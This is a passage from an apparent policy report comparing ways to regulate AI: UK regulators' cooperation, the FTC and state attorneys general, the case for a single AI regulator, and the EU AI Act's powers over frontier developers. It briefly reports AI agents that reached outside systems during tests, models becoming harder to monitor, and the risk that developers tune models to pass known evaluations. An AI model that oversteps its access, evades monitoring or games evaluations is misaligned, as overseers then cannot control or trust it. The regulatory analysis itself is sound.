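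The tone had hardened by 16 November, when the DRCF (2026) published the four regulators' letter to ministers, including the Chancellor, about personal agents and what the regulators expected of the firms launching them. The regulators wrote that some firms had come to them early, but that "engagement has not been consistently early or open across the relevant regulators". Loosemore (2026), in *Latest Agentic Score*, quotes the sentence and reads it as a warning to all the big technology companies.

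KBY Technologies, which worked from two published accounts of the letter, lists what the regulators expect. Before launch, a company must check whether it needs authorisation and put safeguards in place against fraud, unexpected sharing of personal data and misleading recommendations. Banks and telecoms companies that make deals with agent providers keep all their duties to their own customers. The regulators said they would not hesitate to use their powers.

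One weakness of relying on existing law is that regulators have little to enforce before an AI agent launches. An agent that arranges loans may need the FCA's permission, but outside finance British law mostly doesn't require a company to show its agent to a regulator first. This is partly why the regulators wrote to ministers about uncooperative firms.

Loosemore, who helped to set up the British government's digital service, also noticed that the letter from the four regulators, which exist mainly to protect consumers, says little about people who send an agent to deal with a public service, for example to claim benefits. As far as Loosemore knew, no senior person in government had published a position on using agents this way.

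### Section 5 of the FTC Act

In the United States, the case for relying on existing agencies and general laws depends heavily on Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair or deceptive acts or practices in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces Section 5 and has authority over most businesses, but not over banks, telephone companies acting as common carriers, or most non-profit organisations.

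A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that affects the consumer's choices. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone. If a company aims its product at children, the test is how an ordinary child would understand the practice. In 2024 the FTC applied the deception rule to DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that DoNotPay had never tested whether the product performed as well as a human lawyer, and the company settled for $193,000.

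Unfairness does not require a misleading claim. The Act sets a three-part test, and a practice is unfair only if it meets every part:

- It causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers.
- Consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury themselves.
- Benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh the injury.

If the companion chatbot's maker were American, the FTC could apply this test to the epilepsy advice. A seizure is an injury to health, which the FTC has long accepted as substantial. It does not ordinarily count emotional distress alone, which could be a problem in other companion chatbot cases. On the second part, the company would say that the girl could have asked her doctor. The FTC might reply that she was fifteen and that the chatbot's answers had sounded confident for several evenings. On the third, the company would list all of its chatbot's benefits,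 but the FTC could argue that the practice in question was only answering medication questions without a safeguard. The FTC would then compare the cost of the safeguard with the injuries it would prevent.

The FTC might lose that argument, but it would have a mandate to make it even if the company had said nothing about health or safety. The British consumer regulator's mandate became doubtful in that situation. The FTC would still need evidence beyond one conversation.

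The FTC gets evidence mainly through civil investigative demands. Its commissioners first pass a resolution that allows compulsory demands on a subject. In November 2023 they passed one for products and services that use AI, valid for ten years, so that staff would not need a new resolution for each case. A commissioner then signs each demand, which must state what conduct is under investigation and which law may apply. It can require documents, written answers or testimony. The company may ask the FTC to narrow or cancel the demand. If the company refuses to comply, the FTC must ask a federal court to enforce it.

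Section 6(b) of the same Act also lets the FTC order companies to answer detailed questions about their business, even when it does not suspect them of wrongdoing. In September 2025 it sent such orders to companies that offer companion chatbots. The law firm Kelley Drye's briefing *AI Chatbots Face Rising Legal and Legislative Scrutiny* lists Google, Character.AI, Meta, Snapchat and OpenAI, and the FTC's announcement also lists xAI.

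In the orders, the FTC asked the companies how they make money from users' attention, what they do with users' data, and how they back up their public claims about safety and suitability for minors. It also asked how they measure and test for harm after releasing a chatbot, and what they do to reduce harm to children. These last questions are close to what an investigator would want to know in the epilepsy case, and the FTC could ask them before anyone had a seizure.

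The study had led to no published findings by early 2026, when Kelley Drye reviewed it. Its visible result by then was pressure for a larger study, with Senators Alex Padilla and Adam Schiff urging the FTC in October 2025 to examine whether chatbot companies can detect and respond to a mental health crisis. Such studies can take years. The FTC sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its report in September 2024. A chatbot company could replace its model several times in that period, so a 6(b) study is better at showing how an industry behaves than at stopping a particular product.

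The FTC's powers also depend on who leads it. Sharma and Rozenshtein warn that agencies under political appointees may change course with each administration. In December 2025, for example, the FTC cited the administration's plan for AI when it cancelled its own 2024 order against Rytr, whose AI tool could write detailed customer reviews for people to post as if they were real. Sharma and Rozenshtein also expect judges to read agencies' statutes more narrowly, now that the Supreme Court has ended the practice of deferring to agencies' own readings, which it did in 2024. Narrower readings would hurt an agency that relies on a few broad words written long before AI more than one with a detailed modern statute. Even when the FTC wins, it can seldom fine a company for a first breach of section 5.

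### State attorneys general

When the FTC does not act, each state's attorney general can still enforce that state's consumer protection law, which usually includes a ban much like the one in section 5 of the FTC Act. PYMNTS's *State AGs Expand AI Enforcement Using Traditional Consumer Protection Laws* (2026) describes how attorneys general now apply consumer protection, licensing, privacy and advertising laws to AI products. It draws on an analysis by the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke, which calls Pennsylvania's enforcement action against Character.AI a landmark.

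The Pennsylvania action is one of a group of cases about products presented as substitutes for licensed professionals. A professional body cannot discipline a chatbot, but licensing laws commonly forbid unlicensed people to practise or to claim a professional title, and a state can try to enforce that ban against the company behind the chatbot. According to PYMNTS, regulators generally don't mind a licensed doctor or lawyer using AI as an assistant, but they object when a company sells the AI as a replacement. The ban would be harder to enforce in the case of the companion chatbot, because it gave medical advice without claiming to be a doctor.

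In January 2026, Kentucky's attorney general sued Character.AI under the state's consumer protection and data privacy laws over alleged dangers to children. California began its inquiry into Grok the same month. Kelley Drye mentions a joint letter in which 42 attorneys general warned that "sycophantic and delusional" chatbot answers may break consumer protection and children's privacy laws. In letters and lawsuits, officials only give their own view of the law, which the companies can contest.

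General laws have a political advantage. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A consumer protection statute that has applied to all kinds of businesses for decades is a much less obvious target than a new law about chatbots. The drawback is that a company may face different interpretations of similar wording in each state.

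### Cooperation cannot create a power

The main objection to cooperation is that it cannot create a power that none of the four British regulators has, so conduct outside all their mandates stays outside them. The regulators accept this. When they proposed new duties to cooperate in 2021, they said that the reasons for any action "should always remain rooted in regulators' primary functions". Their March 2026 paper leaves out the wider social and environmental risks of agents because these fall outside the members' remits.

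If the company in the epilepsy case had made no claims about health or safety, the forum's four members could share all their information and still find that none of them clearly had authority over the advice. The MHRA is not a member, though the forum holds quarterly discussions with other regulators. Adding the MHRA would probably change little, because the chatbot is likely to fall outside its mandate too.

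Supporters of existing agencies can concede the point and still defend most of their position. The four mandates together cover much more than any one of them, and some apparent gaps disappear when the right agency takes the case, as the ICO did with standalone Grok's pictures of real women. Sharing documents also helps with evidence gaps, because one regulator may hold what another needs for a case it already has the authority to bring.

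Where no agency covers a harm, defenders of existing agencies would extend the mandate of one that already has investigators. Britain is doing this by bringing standalone chatbots under Ofcom. The change is slow, but a new regulator would need a new statute as well as time to set up. Defenders who take this route can no longer claim that existing law is sufficient. They can more defensibly claim that it is the right place to start, and that a legislature can usually fix a gap more easily than it can replace the whole system.

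Relying on existing agencies works best where a gap lies just beyond some agency's mandate, and is harder for internal deployment. If a frontier developer ran an unreleased model in its own offices and the model broke into another company's systems, there would be no misled customer for the CMA to protect, no user for Ofcom and no financial service for the FCA. The ICO's enquiries in October about agents that reportedly reached outside systems during tests came closest to such a case. The ICO could ask how the companies had protected people's data, but it had no authority to decide whether the models were safe to run.

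## The case for a single AI regulator

No British regulator has a general power to stop a company from releasing an unsafe AI model. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, wants Parliament to create a regulator with that power. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published on 14 September after an inquiry of more than a year, calls the law on AI "patchy and confused". Many regulators deal with some of the harms, but nobody coordinates their work, and the committee concludes that some people will be harmed and have no way to get redress.

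One of its examples is software that flags workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause. A flagged worker may not know that software was involved. If she finds out, she could complain to the ICO about the use of her data or to the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) about discrimination, or she could go to an employment tribunal. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* counts at least 13 British regulators with some responsibility for AI. A single regulator would at least give her an obvious place to start.

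The committee's other main complaint is that British laws that could cover AI apply mainly once someone deploys a system, according to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), a summary issued with the report. This makes the organisation that uses the system responsible, rather than the company that designed it. The committee thinks large developers have far too much freedom to pass liability to these deployers, which are often smaller and badly placed to find or fix a fault.

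Suppose a bank, a clinic and a letting agency all rent the same model, and it gives worse answers to people who write in imperfect English. The FCA might hear about the bank and a health regulator about the clinic, while the letting agency's customers might not complain to anyone. Each regulator could tell its own firm to stop using the model, but none of the firms can retrain it. A body with authority over AI as a whole could connect the three cases and make the developer repair the model once. This is probably the best argument for a single regulator, because the existing agencies could connect the cases by cooperating better but still couldn't make the developer repair the model.

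At a February hearing of the Joint Committee on Human Rights, committee member Baroness Chakrabarti compared AI with medicines. She argued that drug companies also do a great deal of good and can do a great deal of damage, and that no developed country would go without a medicines regulator (*Uncorrected oral evidence*, 2026). She then asked the ICO, Ofcom and the EHRC whether any of them could refuse approval for a new AI product. The ICO's witness said that companies must consult it about high-risk uses of personal data, but that it has no veto. The EHRC's witness said that it had no such power either.

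Andrew Breeze of Ofcom questioned the comparison with medicines. If AI is more like electricity, a general-purpose technology, governments would normally leave it to the regulators of the sectors it affects most. He did not say which comparison was right. The comparison with medicines does have a weakness, because regulators approve a drug for particular conditions, based on trials in patients who have them, and a general-purpose model has no such list of uses. A regulator could test a model for specific dangers or approve it for one job, but could not sensibly certify it as safe for everything.

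### What the committee proposes

The committee wants an AI Bill that sorts systems by risk and places heavier duties on the riskier ones. Rijo (2026) describes its main parts in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*. The Bill would state broad principles and leave the detail to codes of practice, which are quicker to update than an Act. It would make some uses illegal, such as subliminal techniques and software that infers people's emotions. The exact list would follow a public consultation. Systems that pose a high risk to human rights would need approval before anyone could supply or deploy them.

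Every company in the supply chain for a high-risk system would also have a due diligence duty to take the steps needed to prevent an unacceptable risk to human rights. The duty would vary with the company's role and the seriousness of the risk. In the shared-model example, the developer would presumably have to test how the model treats different groups of people, and the bank would have to check how the model behaves with the bank's customers. The CMA's guidance, by contrast, starts with the business that deploys an AI agent.

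A new independent body would enforce all this. Members of the public could bring it their concerns, and it would monitor harms, write codes of practice, set transparency requirements and punish companies that break the rules. Rijo adds that it could take systems off the market. The committee is asking for a wider mandate and new remedies as well as a new agency. Parliament could in principle grant the mandate and remedies without creating the agency.

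Much would depend on how the regulator classified systems. The committee's examples of low-risk AI include shopping and planning social events. The companion chatbot in the epilepsy case, sold for everyday questions, could easily have started in the same class and so needed no approval. If classification followed the maker's description of the product, the new regime would have the same gap as the MHRA's. The regulator would need to look at what people actually use a chatbot for, and move it to a higher class when that use becomes riskier.

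The committee's most far-reaching proposal would prohibit the development and supply of very powerful systems that risk "widespread and very serious harm", including through an ability to evade human control. It gives artificial general intelligence and superintelligence as examples. Somebody would have to decide whether a model posed such a risk, ideally before its developer finished building it. The AI Security Institute has the expertise to test such models, but it has no statutory powers, and developers work with it voluntarily.

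The committee also wants the Bill to give full effect to the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, which Britain has signed but not ratified. This may add less than it appears to, because the regulators who gave evidence in February understood the convention as bringing together existing standards, and the ICO's witness said it would not materially change the ICO's powers.

### The overdue response

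The government was due to reply by 14 November but had not done so by 17 November, when a group of campaigners and academics complained to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham. Their letter, Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), appeared online on 1 December. They asked for an independent regulator with enough "capacity, power and resources", and for a law without exemptions that would weaken people's rights. Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* also records that the deadline passed with no commitments.

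Ministers have not ruled out a single AI regulator. In a letter to another committee on 23 September, the AI minister, Narayan (2026), wrote that the government was examining how "existing institutions" needed to respond and was keeping the full range of interventions under consideration. This wording is compatible with almost any policy, though its starting point is the institutions Britain already has.

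The government promised legislation in the King's Speech of July 2024, but only to place requirements on developers of the most powerful models. Such a law might do nothing for the flagged worker. The government could therefore keep its promise and still reject most of what the committee wants.

### Merger, new agency or lead agency

"A single AI regulator" can mean at least three designs. Parliament could merge existing agencies, add an AI agency beside them, or appoint a lead agency to coordinate them. The table shows what each design would do if Parliament changed only the structure and the powers it needs.

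| Design | Mandates | Evidence | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merger | The new body inherits the old mandates and any gaps between them | Teams can share files inside one body, unless a statute limits their use | Each old law keeps its own penalties until Parliament aligns them |
| New AI agency | The new statute sets its mandate, and older agencies keep theirs | Files must cross a new boundary, so the agency needs legal gateways | It has its own penalties, and needs rules to avoid punishing a company twice |
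| Lead agency | Each agency keeps its mandate | Each agency keeps its files, unless the leader gains a right to request them | Each agency keeps its own penalties |

The Joint Committee's proposal appears to add a new agency alongside the existing regulators. Its summary gives the body new functions and does not mention abolishing the ICO, Ofcom or any other regulator. The flagged worker would have a clear point of contact, but the ICO would still have a mandate over her data and the EHRC over discrimination. The new agency would therefore need another set of agreements with existing regulators about who leads.

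Policy Connect's *An Ethical AI Future* proposes something closer to a lead agency. A central statutory body would convene the existing regulators, perhaps by taking charge of the DRCF, identify gaps and deal with overlaps. It would also have "strong regulatory authority", so the design is a hybrid. The Conservative peer Lord Holmes, in *the urgent need for uk ai legislation now*, argues for a single bill covering the whole economy. His AI (Regulation) Bill would create an AI Authority, whose main tasks would include aligning the regulators' approaches and looking for gaps between them. A lead agency without a mandate of its own can find gaps, but it can only report them to ministers.

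In the epilepsy case, merging the DRCF's four members with the MHRA would spare the family from working out whom to call. The merged body could pass the conversation log from its data protection team to its consumer team without a gateway, but it would have no more authority over the medical advice than the five regulators have now. A new agency would have that authority only if its statute covered the advice.

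### What mergers have changed

At the end of 2003, Ofcom replaced five separate bodies that dealt with commercial television, radio, broadcasting standards, telecoms and the radio spectrum. Section 393 of the Communications Act 2003 restricts what Ofcom can disclose about a business, but allows disclosure that helps Ofcom carry out any of its own functions. A team working on broadcasting can therefore use what a telecoms team has learned. Previously, it would have had to ask another agency.

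Ofcom's penalties never became uniform, which shows that a single regulator does not bring a single penalty cap. Ofcom can fine the BBC up to £250,000, but a telecoms company up to 10% of its turnover in the relevant business. Under the Online Safety Act the limit is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. There are good reasons to treat a public broadcaster and a global platform differently.

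The merger did not give Ofcom automatic authority over new forms of communication. Ofcom gained responsibility for postal services in 2011, general regulation of the BBC in 2017 and online safety in 2023, each through a new legal instrument. Breeze described Ofcom to the Joint Committee as a "converged communications regulator", but said in the same answer that some activities of AI chatbots and image generators did not fall squarely within its online safety remit, as the case of standalone Grok had just shown.

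The Netherlands went further in aligning its laws. In April 2013 it merged its competition authority, its post and telecoms regulator and its consumer authority into the Authority for Consumers and Markets (ACM). Article 7 of the law that established the ACM has allowed it from the start to use information obtained for one task in any of its others. A second law simplified and aligned many of the procedures and powers inherited from the three bodies, but it did not take effect until August 2014, sixteen months after the merger.

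The ACM also had to wait for a statute when its work expanded. The Digital Services Act applied across the EU from 17 February 2024, and the Dutch government had chosen the ACM as the main national regulator. The ACM had the staff and the experience, but it had no legal power to enforce the Act until the Dutch implementing law took effect on 4 February 2025, almost a year later.

After the financial crisis, the US Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which moved consumer protection functions from seven federal agencies to a new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) and gave it new powers. Most of the seven agencies also supervised banks or ran housing programmes, and critics said they had treated consumers as a secondary concern. The CFPB opened in July 2011 with consumer protection as its main job.

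When Congress moved these functions to the CFPB, it also strengthened the law. It let the CFPB examine many nonbank lenders, such as payday lenders, which no federal agency had routinely examined before. It added a ban on "abusive" practices to the older bans on unfair and deceptive ones, and allowed financial penalties for a first breach, which the FTC can seldom impose under section 5. These changes would have been large even if Congress had given the new powers to an existing agency, so it is hard to credit the CFPB's results to its structure.

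Even this reform left the work divided. Banks with assets of $10 billion or less stayed with their old supervisors for routine examinations, and the FTC kept its authority over many non-bank lenders. In *Does CFPB Oversight Crimp Credit?* (2018), the economists Andreas Fuster, Matthew Plosser and James Vickery compared mortgage lending by banks above and below the $10 billion threshold. Lending under a federal programme used by riskier borrowers fell at the banks that the CFPB supervised, but their other mortgage lending rose, so the total barely changed. This is evidence against the common fear that specialist regulators stifle the business they oversee, but weaker evidence that customers were safer.

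The CFPB has also shown the danger of giving one agency so much power. In February 2025 its acting director, appointed by a new administration, ordered staff to stop almost all of their work. Consumers kept some protection because the state attorneys general and the FTC could still enforce their own laws. If one body held every power over AI, a hostile minister or a bad chief executive could do more damage there than at any one of thirteen agencies.

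Evaluations of mergers seldom show whether people ended up better protected. In *Reorganising central government* (2010), the National Audit Office, which examines public spending for Parliament, counted more than 90 changes to British departments and public bodies in about four years. It found that most could not show value for money, because their aims were vague and nobody had tracked the costs and benefits properly. These findings are weak evidence about whether an AI regulator would work, but they suggest that Parliament should define success in advance, for instance by setting a target number of weeks between a serious complaint and a binding order.

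### The break-up of the Financial Services Authority

Britain has also tried the reverse. From 2001 the Financial Services Authority (FSA) regulated almost the whole financial industry, checking both whether banks were sound and whether they treated customers fairly. Several large banks then failed or needed rescue in the crisis of 2007 and 2008. The FSA's own December 2011 report on the failure of the Royal Bank of Scotland found that its supervisors had given too little attention to capital and liquidity, which help a bank absorb losses on bad loans and repay lenders who withdraw their money.

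Parliament split the FSA in April 2013. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, took over supervising the soundness of banks and insurers, and the FCA took over supervising their conduct. Each got its own objectives so that neither job would be neglected in favour of the other. The PRA can also block FCA actions that might threaten financial stability, a power that no member of the DRCF has over another.

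A failure at the bank TSB shows how the split works. In April 2018 TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many could not use their accounts properly for weeks. This concerned both regulators because it harmed customers and raised doubts about the bank's resilience. They investigated jointly, and in December 2022 the FCA fined TSB £29.75 million and the PRA fined it £18.9 million. Two agencies can therefore act on the same facts without either waiting for the other. But the fines came more than four and a half years after the failure, and a single regulator might not have needed as long.

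The FSA's history is a serious warning to anyone who wants one body to handle both chatbot complaints and catastrophic risks. Daily complaints can easily crowd out work on a disaster that has not happened yet. The FSA was responsible for both kinds of work, and its work on preventing a crisis suffered. The comparison has limits, because American banks also failed under a system with several regulators. Weak capital rules and a political preference for light regulation would probably have undermined supervision under any design.

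The split also did not determine what the law covered. The FCA gained authority over consumer credit, including payday loans, only in April 2014, when Parliament transferred it from the Office of Fair Trading. A cap on the cost of payday loans followed in January 2015 because Parliament had required one.

### Spain and Ireland under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act allows a closer comparison because member states enforce the same law through different institutions. Each state had to name its authorities by 2 August 2025, including at least one market surveillance authority, which investigates products already on sale. The Act lets states choose how many to have, as long as one serves as the point of contact.

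Spain created a dedicated AI agency, AESIA, in August 2023, a year before the EU AI Act entered into force. Ireland gave the job to existing regulators. By September 2025 it had named 15 authorities, including its central bank, data protection commission, medicines regulator and media regulator, and it planned a central AI Office to coordinate them.

Even in Spain, AESIA would share the work with other bodies under the draft law that the government approved in March 2025. The data protection agency would supervise certain biometric systems, the central bank would supervise AI that assesses creditworthiness, and the electoral authority would deal with systems that affect elections. The AI Act encourages this kind of division, since it generally makes financial supervisors responsible for overseeing high-risk AI used by the financial firms they regulate. Ireland started with several regulators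 and wants to add a central body, so the two countries have arrived at rather similar arrangements, with a hub and several specialists.

The Spanish and Irish systems differ in how a case begins. A Spanish company with a new product for sorting job applications would mostly deal with AESIA. An Irish company would have to find the right authority among the 15, though the central office should help. But an Irish medicines inspector who finds a faulty diagnostic tool already understands the hospital where it is used and may have visited its maker before.

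The powers are much the same in Spain and Ireland. The Act lets market surveillance authorities demand documentation and, under strict conditions, source code. It also sets the same penalty caps everywhere, up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for prohibited practices. A general companion chatbot would probably not count as high-risk in either country, so the Act's strictest duties would not cover it. The European Commission's AI Office, rather than either country's authorities, enforces the Act's rules for general-purpose models. The rules on penalties have applied only since August 2025, too short a period to tell whether AESIA or the Irish authorities investigate faster.

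### The case for several specialised bodies

According to the transcript on openparliament.ca, Taylor Owen, who studies media and technology policy at McGill University, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that an earlier federal bill would have created one body to regulate a broad variety of AI products, much as the EU had done. Owen doubted that Canada or many other countries were still heading that way, and expected safety capacity to develop in different regulators instead, each suited to the kind of AI and the sector it oversees.

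This was partly a forecast, but Owen also thought it would work best to put most consumer uses of AI under an online harms regulator, with duties on companies to assess risks and be open about them. Owen considered emergencies and systemic risks "fundamentally different" and thought they needed separate treatment, as risks to the financial system and to health care already get. The FSA's experience gives this argument some support. A team that reads complaints about chatbots and a team that tests models for dangerous abilities need different staff and would compete for the same budget.

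British bodies have made similar arguments. In 2020 the Committee on Standards in Public Life, which advises the Prime Minister on ethics in public office, concluded that the UK did not need a new AI regulator. Legal Futures' *Standards committee backs AI "regulatory assurance body"* quotes its reason, that such a regulator "would inevitably overlap with existing regulatory bodies". The committee preferred a central body that would advise regulators and look for gaps, and supported plans to put the government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation on a statutory footing. The government never gave the centre that footing, and in 2024 turned it into a unit inside a department, a change that is easy to make when an advisory body has no statutory basis.

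At the February hearing, Mary-Ann Stephenson, who chairs the EHRC, told the Joint Committee that "AI is not one thing", and prioritised better funding for existing regulators over new structures. She thought health care was well regulated and social security much less so. As an example, she described how the tax authority, HMRC, had tried to find people who claimed child benefit after leaving the country. In 63% of the cases, they had not left permanently. This was partly because travel records could miss a return journey, such as when someone flew out of Northern Ireland and came back by land from the Republic.

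The child benefit case can support either side. Someone who favours specialists would give an existing body stronger powers over automated benefit decisions, because the regulator would need to understand how families travel and claim. A supporter of a single regulator would reply that social security has weak oversight because Britain built its regulatory system sector by sector. Both proposals need a new duty on HMRC to check such data before stopping a family's money, and the body enforcing that duty would need someone who knows about the Irish border.

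Specialisation is harder to defend where no specialist exists. On 18 November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety, including the lack of statutory access to models, compulsory incident reporting and a power to halt deployment. Merging all 13 regulators would not fill any of these three gaps, because none of the 13 has a general power of this kind. Owen's approach could fill them, but only with a body that specialises in frontier developers. Parliament would have to create that body or establish the AI Security Institute in statute, and could do either without first deciding who should handle complaints about chatbots.

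## The case for direct powers over frontier developers

The three powers that MPs found missing in Britain already exist in the European Union. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand access to a general-purpose AI model and to have it withdrawn from the market, and developers of the most capable models must report serious incidents to the Commission. It can use these powers on the company that builds a model, whether the model is used in a bank or a toy. California, New York and Illinois have also passed laws aimed at frontier developers. These laws mostly require companies to publish and report information, and give officials much less power to demand more.

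### Why start with the developer

One model can serve every sector. In the example, a bank, a clinic and a letting agency all rent the same faulty model. An investigator who starts with the developer needs only one case, and if the developer fixes the model, the letting agency's customers also benefit, although they never complained.

The developer also knows things that nobody else does, such as what data went into the model, which dangers its tests found before release, what changed between versions and what other customers have reported. A regulator that questions the bank can learn how the bank used the model, but not whether the developer had known about the fault for a year. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt argue in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) that AI agents widen this knowledge gap between the companies that build models and those that deploy them.

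Without the power to demand information, officials depend on what companies choose to tell them. According to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), Brando Benifei, who led work on the AI Act in the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of a serious incident at OpenAI in July from a company blog post.

There are few enough frontier developers that a small team of specialists could get to know each of them well, whereas thousands of companies deploy their models. Some dangers, such as a model that helps someone build a weapon, also don't belong to any sector whose regulator would naturally take the case.

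Curl and Rozenshtein think a rule is likely to work better the more precisely it identifies the actor best placed to prevent the harm, though they do not recommend particular policies. For a fault in the model, that actor is usually the developer, but it would be the bank if the developer had warned its customers about the fault and the bank had ignored the warning.

The developer does not hold all the facts. In the epilepsy case, the company that ran the chatbot kept the conversation, and a developer that only supplied the model might have no copy. The same model can also behave differently in different places. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run a small vending machine business. A later version, with a second AI agent acting as chief executive, did much better in Anthropic's offices. At the Wall Street Journal, the same system lost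 more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. An investigator who had looked only at the results from Anthropic's offices would not have expected these failures.

This is a good reason to question deployers as well, but investigators would still need to question the developer, because the newspaper could not have explained why the model was so easy to talk into giving things away.

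### Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act

PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* lists the AI Act's two sets of duties for companies that place general-purpose models on the EU market. Every such company must keep technical documentation, give necessary information to businesses that build on its model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. A company whose model poses "systemic risk", a label for the most capable models, must also test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Commission's AI Office enforces both sets.

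If the AI Office suspected that a new model could break into power companies' networks, and that its developer's safeguards were weaker than the developer said, the Office would have three powers it could use.

*Article 91* lets the Commission ask a developer for the documents it must keep under the Act, and for "any additional information" the Commission needs to judge whether the developer is complying. The request must give its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline and the fines for a false or incomplete answer. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer first. The Commission's scientific panel of independent experts can also prompt a request when it needs information for its work. In the power company case, the AI Office would ask for the developer's tests of the model's hacking ability and for evidence that the safeguards work.

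This power to obtain information is broad, but the questions must concern compliance with the AI Act, so the Commission could not use Article 91 to investigate a breach of consumer law. The article also does not mention interviewing engineers or entering offices. The developer's lawyers may answer for it, though the company remains responsible for what they say.

*Article 92* allows the AI Office to test the model itself, after consulting a board of member states' representatives. It may do so if the information obtained under Article 91 was not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate systemic risks across the EU, in particular after an alert from the scientific panel. The second reason matters a great deal for catastrophic risks, because the AI Office does not first have to suspect that the developer has broken a rule.

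The Act mentions access to source code and access through an API, the connection that ordinary business customers use. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) specifies that the Commission may ask for the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model behaves. The Commission may also ask for access to the computers that run the model, and for any level of access that the developer gives its own employees. The developer must not impose limits that materially impede the evaluation.

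The Commission can also require the developer to switch off logging that would record the tests. Otherwise, the developer could see the questions and train its model to answer them safely while leaving the underlying danger in place. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, these rules start on 10 August 2026.

Finally, *Article 93* lets the Commission ask a developer to comply with the duties on documentation and copyright, or to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". It can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Developers can offer commitments instead, and the Commission can make these binding. A developer that refuses a request can be fined.

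Under Article 93, the Commission needs an evaluation before it can ask for safeguards against a systemic risk, but a recall need only be "necessary and appropriate". A recall without an evaluation would probably be hard to defend in court. In practice the AI Office would want to test the model that might attack power companies before asking for safeguards or a recall, which makes the testing power in Article 92 the most important of the three powers for dangerous capabilities.

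### What changed in 2026

The developers' duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission had to wait another year to enforce them. For models on the market before August 2025, it must wait until August 2027, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*. Developers replace their best models often, so each month the delay covers fewer of the models in use.

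In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The regulation left Articles 91 to 93 unchanged but gave the AI Office additional powers over finished AI products. The AI Office now has exclusive responsibility for most products whose maker also built the underlying model, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT, and for AI systems inside the largest online platforms and search engines. Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence authority governance in Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* records that these powers began to apply on 2 August 2026.

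These powers include several that Article 91 lacks. Officials can enter a company's premises, copy its records, ask staff for explanations and seal rooms during an inspection. They can also order the company to keep data and explain how its system works. The AI Office may use what it collects for any purpose of the AI Act, so it could presumably use a document from a chatbot inspection in a case about the underlying model.

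The AI Office can search only premises in the EU, and the largest American developers do much of their research elsewhere. The amendment also delayed the Act's duties on high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Until those dates, the AI Office can search a developer's European offices to enforce the Act's bans and transparency rules, but not its most demanding rules for products.

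### How the Commission has used its powers

Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Until then, Mätzler had found the AI Office's approach "very cooperative". The requests were titled "Simple request for information", which Mätzler thought misleading.

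According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said the Commission had asked developers of some of the most advanced models how they stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model. It had also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety advice from outsiders and how they monitor a model's use after release. She did not name the companies. Separately, the Commission asked more than 30 companies about copyright, choosing those that had not published the summary of their training data or had ignored informal questions.

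A company that does not answer can expect a second request and then a fine. This gives a developer some room to delay, but it also gives the Commission a record of the refusal.

The Commission's public tone then sharpened. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes a spokesman who said on 11 September that "in extreme cases" the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that Euronews named the two companies in October as recipients of requests. Both had supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office had found them insufficient. The subjects Virkkunen listed in October closely match those of August, so these may be the same requests. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents behind the requests.

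In November the Commission went back to both companies to ask how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. No evaluation under Article 92 or measure under Article 93 had become public by the start of December.

In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three campaign groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, ask the Commission to follow its questions with evaluations and, where necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also point out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers report about themselves, such as how much computing power they used or how a model did in tests. The criticism is fair, since the case has so far consisted of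 questions. But the questions may be a necessary stage, because the Commission can lawfully carry out an evaluation to check compliance only when the answers are insufficient.

### National authorities and high-risk systems

*Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) describes a "hybrid" model that divides enforcement between the Commission and the member states. National market surveillance authorities will carry out most investigations, as Orrick (2024) expected when the Act was nearly finished.

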